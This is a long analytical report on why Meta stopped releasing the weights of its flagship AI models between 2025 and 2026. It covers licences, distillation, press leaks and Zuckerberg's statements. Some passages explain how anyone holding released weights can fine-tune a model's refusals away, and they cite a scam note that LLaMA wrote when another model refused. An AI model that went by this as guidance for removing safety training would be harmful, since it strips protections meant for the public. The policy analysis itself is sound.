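# Meta's 2025 retreat from openly releasing its most capable AI models

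## Open weights, and how Meta released its models before 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. From 2023 to early 2025 it let people outside the company download its best models, called Llama, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models on their own servers. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was poorly received. That summer Meta reorganised its AI work, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source". Its next flagship (the most capable model a developer offers at a given time) was Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, which nobody outside Meta could download. Meta released the weights of a later Muse model in October 2026, but according to press accounts it was not the company's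 strongest.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After training on trillions of words, the model can write an essay or a computer program. Developers state a model's size in parameters, which for this report's purposes are the same as weights, so a "65B" model has 65 billion of them.

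An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, can be downloaded by anyone. People with enough hardware can then run the model, inspect it and change it. With a closed model, users send in a question and get back an answer, but the developer keeps the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes several levels of access short of open weights. Some models are available only inside the company. Others are open to the public only through an app, or through a paid interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Sometimes customers can adjust a model that they cannot download. People in the field usually call all of these models closed. The practical difference is that the operator of a closed model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer, or replace the model overnight.

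Releasing a model's weights openly has benefits. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university or small firm that wants to study one or adapt it to a minority language mostly has to start from someone else's weights. A hospital can also run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else.

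"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", and Meta's habit of applying it to Llama annoyed the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software. In 2024 the organisation extended its definition to AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to supply the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that it may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. The terms must leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. When volunteers checked models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo (from the research institute AI2) and a few others passed, but Llama 2 did not. The organisation had already complained in 2023, in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, that Meta was confusing the term with "resources available to some users under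 some conditions", which seems a fair description of the licences. The distinction that matters for why Meta pulled back from open releases, though, is whether people can download the weights.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, then releases the weights, and ten thousand people download them. A month later, a researcher finds that the model will write working malware if the request is phrased a certain way. If the model were closed, the developer could fix the problem on its own servers, and every user would get the fixed version. With the weights released, the developer can replace the file on its page, but the ten thousand downloaded copies will still work, and anyone who has one can keep using it or share it.

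The refusals don't last either. One of the downloaders collects phishing requests, writes a suitable email for each, and trains the model a little further on the pairs until it complies. Further training of a finished model on a small set of examples is called fine-tuning, and the developer used it to teach the model to refuse. The downloader then uploads the modified model under a new name, so others can use it without having his skill.

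Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users. It does little to stop motivated users, who can find a copy elsewhere. Researchers have looked for ways to make safeguards survive tampering. In the most promising result Bengio and colleagues report, removing harmful material from the training data withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. They also note that nobody can yet reliably measure how well such defences work against real attackers.

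A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to judge what the model could do after other people have trained it further, which is harder to test than what it does on the day of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers assess the worst case by fine-tuning the model maliciously themselves. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The Singapore paper also describes a risk in withholding weights, which for some models might concentrate a great deal of power, as well as the risk that publishing the weights of others might enable acute misuse.

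### Distillation, and two ways to count parameters

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer has a large, expensive "teacher" answer many questions, then trains a smaller "student" to produce the same answers. The student usually performs better than it would if trained on ordinary text alone, and it costs much less to run than the teacher. Anyone with access to a closed model can try this, but the company that runs it can limit the number of questions, ban the account, or forbid the practice in its terms. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows. They can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which provides more information for training the student than the chosen word alone. A developer can also distill its own models, keeping the teacher private and publishing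 the students.

A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each word. These are the same in an ordinary ("dense") model, which uses every parameter for every word. They differ in a mixture-of-experts model, where the designer splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called "experts", and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each word. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that are always in use and 64 experts of 5 billion each, with the router picking two at a time. It would have 330 billion parameters in total, but only 20 billion would be active for any given word. The total determines how much memory the model needs, because all the experts have to be loaded. The active count roughly determines how much computing each word takes. A developer can accurately quote either figure for the same model, so a comparison of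 two models' sizes means little unless one knows which figure it uses.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The company said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but the licence allowed only noncommercial research. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. It gave preventing misuse as one reason for these restrictions.

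The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a link that lets users copy a file from one another's computers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. VICE called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by sharing its models with researchers.

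In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They granted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta must have expected the weights to spread and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also argued that a company can update a centralised model in response to abuse, whereas a released model stays available to criminals permanently. One of their examples was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and soon took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. The researchers could do nothing about the copies of LLaMA itself. The senators asked Meta, among other things, whether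 it had any policy on when a model should not be available to the public.

Meta continued to release its language models after the leak. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months later, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and, this time, to use in commercial products. The licence had two notable restrictions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The licence also barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve large language models outside the Llama family, including by distillation.

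Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, concluded that the first restriction would apply to Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users that year, and probably to TikTok and WeChat. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told her that it looked like a way to keep large competitors from benefiting. The licence text that Meta posted with the model supports his reading, because it counts users in the calendar month before the release date. The restriction therefore applied to companies that were already Meta's large rivals in June 2023, but not to a start-up that grew past 700 million users in 2025. It affected almost no one else. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than any state-of-the-art language model of the previous few years.

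Meta had also done more safety work this time, or at least documented more of it. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta had people try to provoke harmful answers about crime, human trafficking, drugs and weapons, then trained the model on what they found. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. However, these protections were part of the weights, so a user who had the weights could remove them with further training.

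Meta's open releases reached their high point on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta put up for download the day it announced the model. It was the largest model Meta had trained, using more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and over 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It was a dense model, meaning it used all 405 billion parameters to process each token. Meta explained in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that it had avoided a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and conceded that the average developer would struggle to use a model of that size. The weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but Meta also supplied a version compressed to one byte per parameter, which could run on a single server.

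Meta claimed that the model rivalled the best closed ones, and an outside measure supports this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score. Its page *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model third of the 67 the group was tracking at the time. The model's score of 128 equals that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from that May and is two points below that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from that June. Anyone could now download a model roughly at the frontier, meaning the level of the best models from any developer.

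The release was also unusually complete. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that it included both the finished 405B model and the pre-trained version, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, so anyone who wanted a 405B model without refusals could start from that. Meta also loosened the licence to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, and it advertised distillation as one of the main reasons to use the 405B. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* kept the 700-million-user limit. Zuckerberg argued in a letter published with the release that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and the company wrote that it wanted open access to become the industry standard.

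### What Meta kept back

Meta did not release every model it built during this period. On 16 June 2023, ten days after the senators' letter and a month before Llama 2, it announced Voicebox, a model that generates speech. From a two-second recording, Voicebox could read any text aloud in a matching voice, an ability suited to the kind of fraud the senators had asked about. Meta released a research paper and some audio samples but withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). It described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech, but evidently did not consider this enough of a safeguard.

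In July 2024, Meta also held back versions of Llama 3 that could handle images, video and speech, because its researchers were still developing them.

Neither system was a flagship language model. Meta published the weights of all its flagship language models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. This pattern looks like a presumption in favour of release, or *default openness*, which a specific danger or an unfinished product could override. Meta had made no binding promise to continue it, and had shown with Voicebox that it would withhold a model if it saw a risk in releasing it.

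Observers have offered four explanations, which can be true together, for why the presumption of open release stopped holding for Meta's flagship between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. One is that Meta's policy never changed, because the company had always reserved the right to keep a model closed and began using it in 2025. Another is that Llama 4 failed as a product, and the new team Meta brought in started without the old team's habits. A third is that Meta was spending too much on its models to keep giving them to competitors, who could copy them or sell access to them. The fourth is that Meta's models were becoming so capable that releasing weights it could never recall was too dangerous.

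## How Meta came to keep its flagship closed, June 2025 to April 2026

All four explanations have to fit the same ten months of events. Meta said little publicly during that time about whether its next flagship would be downloadable, so most of what outsiders learned came from reporters' anonymous sources. Some of these sources turned out to be right. Others described options that Meta was still weighing, and websites that rewrote the stories tended to report those options as decisions.

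### Scale AI and the new division

In June 2025, two months after it released Llama 4, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a start-up that mainly supplied training data to AI developers. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, puts the price at $14.3 billion and says the shares were non-voting. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*.

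Meta's minority stake in Scale carried no votes, so it didn't give Meta control of the company. Meta seems to have paid mainly for Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, who left to run Meta's AI work. eWeek's *From 'Llama' to 'Avocado'* (2025) describes the deal as an acquisition of Wang "and several top engineers".

Wang had worked with open weights before. While Meta and Scale were still negotiating, Fortune (2025) reported that Scale had recently worked with Meta and the US Department of Defense to build Defense Llama, a military model based on Llama 3. Meta had also invested in Scale's previous funding round. Hiring Wang is therefore not enough by itself to show that Zuckerberg already wanted to close the next model.

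In a memo to staff on 30 June, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang became the company's first chief AI officer and head of the division. MSL absorbed the teams that built Meta's foundation models and AI products, as well as its research laboratory, FAIR, and gained a new lab to develop the next generation of models. This put everyone at Meta who might build a successor to Llama under Wang. Meta did not publish the memo, but as Zuckerberg's own account of the reorganisation, it is much better than most of the later evidence.

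The new lab was called TBD Lab. By September it reportedly had about 50 members (Fortune, 2025). Meta had recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of which released the weights of its best models. eWeek names Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, among the new arrivals. Some pay offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Meta confirmed to Fortune that one recruit, Ethan Knight, had resigned after less than a month. He returned to OpenAI.

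### The talks about Behemoth

The first report that Meta might keep its flagship closed came two weeks after the memo. On 14 July 2025, Eli Tan of the New York Times, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, wrote that a few senior members of MSL, including Wang, had talked the previous week about abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed model. Meta had announced Behemoth in April but had not released it.

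Investing.com's *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025), a summary of the article, reports that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of poor results in internal tests. The teams working on it stopped running new tests once Meta announced MSL. The talks about a closed model were preliminary and had not led to a decision, and any change would need Zuckerberg's approval.

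The two sources described a conversation among a few people about what to build next. They did not claim that Zuckerberg had agreed, or that Meta would stop releasing models. But Analytics India Magazine reported that the senior staff were "now believed to be developing a closed-source model", and listed the plan to abandon Behemoth among its key takeaways. Anyone who read only this version would have thought Meta had already decided, nine months before the launch.

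One reason to trust the underlying report is that Kalley Huang of The Information, a technology news site, backed it up, as Siegler points out in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*. Siegler also suspected that some of the people talking to reporters wanted to pressure Meta to stay open. If so, they had a motive to exaggerate how close Meta was to closing its model, although that would not explain why they told Tan that nothing was final.

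Meta answered on the record that its position was unchanged, and at the end of July Zuckerberg published his memo on superintelligence, in which he promised to be careful about what to open-source. Neither statement settled whether Meta would openly release its next flagship. Later writers sometimes read more into the memo than he had written. Chang and Hsiao write in *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization* that he reportedly confirmed Meta would not open-source models capable of superintelligence, a much firmer position than a promise to be careful.

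Little was heard of Behemoth during the rest of 2025. When Meta restructured its AI teams again later that year, a blog post by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, treated Behemoth's abandonment as fact. In October Meta laid off staff at FAIR, and Chang and Hsiao say the layoffs contributed to the resignation of Yann LeCun, one of the company's best-known scientists and perhaps its most prominent advocate of open models. Tan's article recalled his prediction that "the platform that will win will be the open one".

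### Avocado

In December the press reported that the new model was code-named Avocado. CNBC's unnamed sources said that people inside Meta had expected to release it before the end of 2025 but were now aiming for the first quarter of 2026, and that it could be a closed model. eWeek, covering CNBC's report, quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that training was going to plan with "no meaningful timing changes". The part of the reply that eWeek quoted did not address whether Meta would release the model's weights.

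CNBC's sources also said that a reason for the change was frustration at Meta that foreign competitors, including Chinese laboratories, had used Llama's design to build rival models. Chang and Hsiao name one of them, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. They add that, according to CNBC's sources, the shift influenced changes in leadership, most notably the departure of Chris Cox, the longtime head of product, from the team that ran Meta's AI work. eWeek attributes the possible closure to "security concerns and stiff competition", but the complaint it describes is about competitors copying Meta's work. It does not mention anyone worrying that members of the public would use the weights to do harm.

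On 10 December Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) went further, stating as fact that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use and was taking part in the day-to-day work. It was less definite about whether Meta would release the weights. People familiar with the matter said Avocado would probably come out in the spring and "may be" closed, which would let Meta control it tightly and sell access.

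Other outlets also dropped that caution when they repeated the story. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* says that Meta was expected to launch Avocado as a closed model. It adds, citing Bloomberg's sources, that open release had lost support inside the company after Llama 4's disappointing performance. Within about a day, two news organisations had published different motives, both from unnamed sources. The motives are compatible, since Meta could have been unhappy with both its imitators and Llama 4.

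Bloomberg's sources also said the team was using other companies' models to train Avocado, a claim that was easier to check later. *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Sun, 2025) reported that one was Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If this was true, Meta was building a possibly closed model with help from a Chinese competitor while some of its staff were complaining that Chinese competitors had used Llama to build theirs.

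Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was the first named executive to describe progress. He told reporters at Davos in January 2026 that MSL had delivered its first important models inside the company that month. According to *Meta Celebrates New Pre-Release AI Model Delivered Internally*, he called them "very good" and said the team was not quite six months into the work. Storyboard18's *Meta's new AI lab delivers first internal models* (2026) also notes that he did not say which models he meant, so his remarks do not confirm that Avocado was among them.

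On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed Avocado from that month until at least May. Its three sources said that in internal tests the model had fallen short of the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*. Avocado beat Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0. Twenty months after Meta had put a model close to the frontier up for download, its AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's own products, but had not decided to do so.

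Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026), in *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, quote Reuters' own source, who also placed the model between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected a launch in May or June. In the reply Reuters printed, a Meta spokesperson did not dispute any of this and said the next model would be good but would matter more as a sign of how fast the company was improving. Zuckerberg had told investors the same in January, when Meta also announced capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year.

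That month, according to Kahn, Meta created another AI group outside Wang's division to supply MSL with data for improving the models. Maher Saba, a vice-president who had worked on virtual reality, led the group and reported to Bosworth. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang.

By the start of April, the press had largely stopped treating the closure as uncertain. On 2 April, The Next Web (2026) described Avocado as proprietary but acknowledged that Meta had made no official statement about it.

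### The plan that Axios reported

Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta was about to release the first models developed under Wang and planned to offer versions of them "eventually" under an open-source licence. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) mentioned this alongside Bloomberg's December report of a closed approach. Both reports could be accurate if Meta meant to launch a closed model and later openly release something derived from it.

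The sources said Meta wanted to keep some pieces of the open versions proprietary and to make sure the versions it released would not add new levels of safety risk. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest new models would stay closed for good, or at least that Meta had no plan to open them. Together these plans amount to a tiered release, in which a developer keeps its strongest model closed and publishes the weights of smaller or older ones. Siegler had guessed the previous July that Meta would adopt this approach.

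Axios does not specify which models would belong to which tier, what pieces Meta would hold back, or how long "eventually" might be. The plan is therefore almost impossible to break, since Meta could keep to it by opening one small model three years later.

The sources in the Axios article explained at length why Meta would open any of its models. Wang thought the company could spread access to AI and give developers an American option. He saw OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly interested in governments and large businesses, whereas Meta was after consumers and wanted its models used as widely as possible. The sources also mentioned safety as a condition on the open versions. But the article gives no reason from any source for keeping the largest models closed. The suggestion that Meta was closed where its biggest models gave it "a competitive edge" comes from a passage that Axios labels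 as its own view, which also notes that Alibaba had recently kept its most powerful Qwen models proprietary. The suggestion may well be correct, but anyone who cites the article as evidence that Meta closed its best models for commercial reasons is citing a journalist's interpretation.

MediaPost blurred these distinctions in its summary of the Axios report. The summary begins by suggesting that Meta might offer a few open versions at first, which reverses the order Axios reported. It later says that Meta would release closed models first "to manage safety risks and protect specifications". Axios' sources had tied both concerns to the later open release and had not given them as the reason for launching closed models first.

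### The launch of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it the company's most powerful model yet and the first in a new series. The model began running the assistant in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai the same day, and Meta promised to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks. Meta did not release the weights, and outside its own products it offered only a "private preview" through an API to selected partners.

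A small company that had built a product on Llama could not download Muse Spark, and it could not pay to use the model either unless Meta picked it as a partner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold access to their models, so Kahn judged Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than theirs.

Meta did not rule out returning to open releases. The announcement ends with the hope "to open-source future versions of the model", and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta set no date. Its 12 May update to the announcement described voice conversations, searches of Facebook Marketplace and the roll-out to glasses, but did not mention downloads or wider access for developers.

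Neither the announcement nor Meta's longer post for a technical audience, *Introducing Muse Spark: Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence* (2026), gives a reason for withholding the weights. The longer post doesn't mention open weights at all, and it says the model's risks are within safe margins "given its deployment context". The omission is odd because Meta had published a long letter in 2024 on why it gave its models away. The four explanations therefore have to rely on statements Meta made at other times, or on inference.

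Both posts also show that Muse Spark was a fairly modest model. Meta called it "small and fast by design" and said larger ones were in development. The plan Axios described would have kept some of the largest models closed and opened others, but at launch Meta kept this small one closed too, so size alone can't explain the decision. Either Meta wanted its best model closed whatever its size, or it meant to open this one, or something made from it, once it had dealt with the conditions Axios reported.

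### How the leaks held up

Avocado was the code name of Muse Spark, according to Quartz's account of Bloomberg's launch coverage. The December reports that Meta's flagship might be closed were therefore about Muse Spark, and Meta did keep its weights closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the model closed without qualification.

Meta also confirmed part of the story about how it had trained the model. A spokesperson said the company used distillation to learn from "openly available AI models", with strict safeguards. The statement, as Quartz quotes it, does not name the models. The claim that Meta used Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

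The launch gave much less support to Bloomberg's strongest claim from December, that Meta was turning to a model that customers pay to use. The Meta AI chatbot remained free, although the company was considering paid subscriptions, and Meta opened the programming interface only to selected partners. Meta may have intended to sell access later, but in April 2026 it had closed the model without yet having much of a business selling it. Any explanation that treats sales as the main motive would have to account for this.

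Meta launched Muse Spark in early April, not in May or June, so either the March reports got the date wrong or Meta moved faster than its own people expected. The reports were more accurate about the model's weaknesses. Meta admitted to gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. In Meta's own figures, reported by Kahn, Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, behind 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 93% for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It came first on a difficult health test, with 42.8%. Kahn cautioned that outsiders had yet to check the figures, which was sensible because Meta had used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores.

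In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a series of smaller open-weight models that it had trained by distillation from Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). With this release, Meta began to provide the open versions described in the tiered plan that Axios had reported.

The July 2025 report is the hardest to check, because it described a discussion rather than a plan, but it fits what followed. The technical post compares Muse Spark with "our previous model, Llama 4 Maverick", a smaller model from the same family as Behemoth, and SiliconANGLE was still describing Maverick as Meta's most capable release two days before the launch. Meta also wrote that MSL had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its methods from scratch. Nine months before 8 April 2026 is early July 2025, the week when Wang and his colleagues reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth. Bosworth's remark in January that the team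 was not quite six months into its work suggests a start later in July, which is roughly consistent with Meta's account.

Meta probably started over in July 2025, but it is much less clear when it decided to keep the result closed. In July the idea still needed Zuckerberg's approval, in December people close to the project were still saying "may", and by April Meta had done it. The timing matters because it affects which explanations are possible. If Meta closed Muse Spark because of something it found in testing, it must have decided late, probably in 2026. Anger at Llama's imitators or disappointment with Llama 4 could have led to the decision at any point, and both were already possible motives when Wang's group first raised the idea. Muse Spark did not exist then, so a test of it cannot have prompted that discussion.

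## The view that Meta's policy never changed

In 2025 Meta denied that it was changing its policy. On 14 July, when the New York Times reported the talks about abandoning Behemoth, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source AI was "unchanged". The spokesperson said that Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, that it had not released everything it developed in the past, and that it expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward", according to a copy of TechCrunch's article on BusinessGhana. Dataconomy reported that Meta repeated the statement after Zuckerberg's memo on superintelligence came out at the end of the month, when asked whether it might restrict its most advanced models.

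If the spokesperson was right, Meta's openness was always conditional, and in 2025 the company applied its conditions to a model that didn't meet them. Zuckerberg had talked about such conditions more than a year earlier, which gives this explanation some credibility, but what he said then is hard to match to what Meta did later.

### The conditions Zuckerberg named in April 2024

The best evidence that Meta's policy never changed is Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), published on 18 April, the day Meta released the first two Llama 3 models. Before Patel raised the subject, Zuckerberg said that he was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything Meta made, and that the company would look at each release separately. He said Meta would not release a model if it showed "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing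 it would be irresponsible.

Patel asked what such a change might look like in Llama 4 or Llama 5. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can do harm, and that this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it. Meta had learned to detect 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour on its social networks. He therefore cared less about which behaviours a model showed than about whether Meta could mitigate them.

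Patel pointed out that anyone can fine-tune the mitigations out of an open-weight model. He imagined a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the safeguards, but said he worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. He argued that if good AI was widespread, defenders could use it to protect their systems. When Patel asked whether that would work against biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he didn't know, and suggested that Meta could leave some knowledge out of a model's training.

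Taken strictly, his condition would have ended open releases as soon as a model had one seriously dangerous ability that fine-tuning could bring back. He clearly didn't take it that strictly, since he was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing models for the foreseeable future. But he said, on the record and without prompting, that safety could one day lead Meta to withhold a model.

Zuckerberg also named conditions unrelated to safety. Patel asked whether Meta would release a model that had cost $10 billion and was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. As an example of how openness could help, he cited the Open Compute Project, in which Meta had published the designs of its servers and data centres. Suppliers standardised on the designs, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. He said Meta could save billions again if outsiders worked out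 how to run Llama 10% more cheaply, because it expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI. He added that Meta would give up little advantage by releasing a model if other companies had competitive ones.

Zuckerberg then distinguished infrastructure, which Meta often shared, from products, which it did not. It had never published Instagram's code, for example. In 2024 he thought of language models as infrastructure, something like a database that outside programmers could improve while Meta's apps stayed distinctive. But he could imagine that "the model ends up being more of the product itself". Releasing it would then turn Meta's own product into a commodity, and the economic calculation would be "trickier". He didn't think Meta was in that position yet.

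Meta's conditions therefore predate 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, remarked that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room" in this interview, and TechCrunch quoted the same passage about a qualitative change. TechCrunch dated the remarks to the summer of 2024, a few months too late. The date matters because Zuckerberg voiced his reservations in April, before he published his strongest case for openness in July.

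Zuckerberg had not turned these reservations into a rule. Patel told him he wished Meta had a written framework, as other laboratories did, naming the findings that would stop an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on harms people were already causing, such as fraud. Meta did not publish such a framework until February 2025.

### The letter of July 2024

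Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on 23 July 2024, alongside the release of Llama 3.1 405B. He told developers that open weights would let them adapt a model to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and avoid depending on a supplier that could change its terms.

He then explained why this suited Meta. He expected AI development to remain very competitive, so releasing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He also wrote that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, whereas an open release would do so for companies that sold access to closed models. He argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives because, as long as everyone had models of a similar generation, governments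 and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors with less of it in check.

The letter did not mention any circumstance in which Meta would keep a flagship model closed. A developer who had read the letter but not heard the interview would have had no reason to expect a closed flagship.

The letter can be reconciled with Meta's later claim, because each of Zuckerberg's arguments depends on a fact that could change. A release gives away little as long as rivals have similar models, openness is safer as long as everyone's models are of a similar generation, and free weights cost Meta no revenue as long as it isn't selling access. He had described similar conditions in April, but in July he also explained why Meta met them. On this reading, he was explaining why open release made sense for Meta at the time and made no promise about later models.

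That reading fits the individual arguments but works less well for the letter as a whole. Zuckerberg also wrote, as Nolan quotes him, that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", and he wanted it to become the industry standard. His case therefore went beyond a calculation about server costs. He was also asking developers to build their businesses on Llama, and they had an interest in knowing when Meta might stop releasing it.

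Others at Meta spoke in the same way. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 Manohar Paluri, a vice-president of generative AI engineering, told a conference it was "ridiculous" to imagine enclosing AI and offering intelligence through an interface. He said AI would progress over the coming decades only "if we go the open route". An engineering executive doesn't set release policy, so his remark is weak evidence of what Meta had decided, though better evidence of what senior people there thought the policy was.

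Even in the April interview, Zuckerberg had mocked the idea that openness was a phase. He told Patel that some investors assumed Meta was giving models away only until it made them proprietary, an assumption that turned out to be partly right. He compared these investors to the Romans before Augustus, who he said could think of peace only as a short rest before an enemy's next attack.

### The memo and the earnings call of July 2025

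In the spring of 2025, shortly after the first Llama 4 models came out, Zuckerberg said in Patel's second *Mark Zuckerberg* interview (2025) that Behemoth had more than 2 trillion parameters and that Meta was trying to work out how an average developer could use "something like this". His answer was distillation. He said a developer could probably capture 90% or 95% of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size, and that for Behemoth this was "the whole value". He still described Meta's approach as building what it wanted and then open-sourcing it.

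He also worried that other companies might be releasing open models only because Meta had pushed them to, and he doubted that they would continue if Meta stopped. He thought Google's Android, which started open and became steadily more closed, showed what could happen.

On 30 July Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, the memo that contains the phrase "careful about what we choose to open source", though most of it is about other subjects. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

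In the memo's passage on openness, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible. He then said that it would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and careful about what it open-sourced. Still, he wrote, a free society required Meta to empower people as much as possible. He did not describe any of the concerns or say which models would raise them. Nolan lists one of them as the risk that AI becomes a force for "replacing large swaths of society", but that phrase comes from a later paragraph about what people might choose to use superintelligence for, and has no particular connection with releasing weights.

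In the memo, Zuckerberg also meant something different by broad access. In 2024 he had wanted people to have the model itself, so that no company could tell them what to build with it. He now wanted them to have an assistant that knew them deeply, on glasses and other devices, and he cited Meta's ability to reach billions of people "across our products". Meta can offer everyone such an assistant without releasing the model's weights.

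On Meta's earnings call that day, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought a return on its enormous spending. According to the transcript, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg replied that it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to keep sharing leading open models. But some models were becoming so large that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta would have to consider whether releasing them was useful or mainly helped competitors. He mentioned safety only after this, saying that approaching "real superintelligence" raised a different set of concerns.

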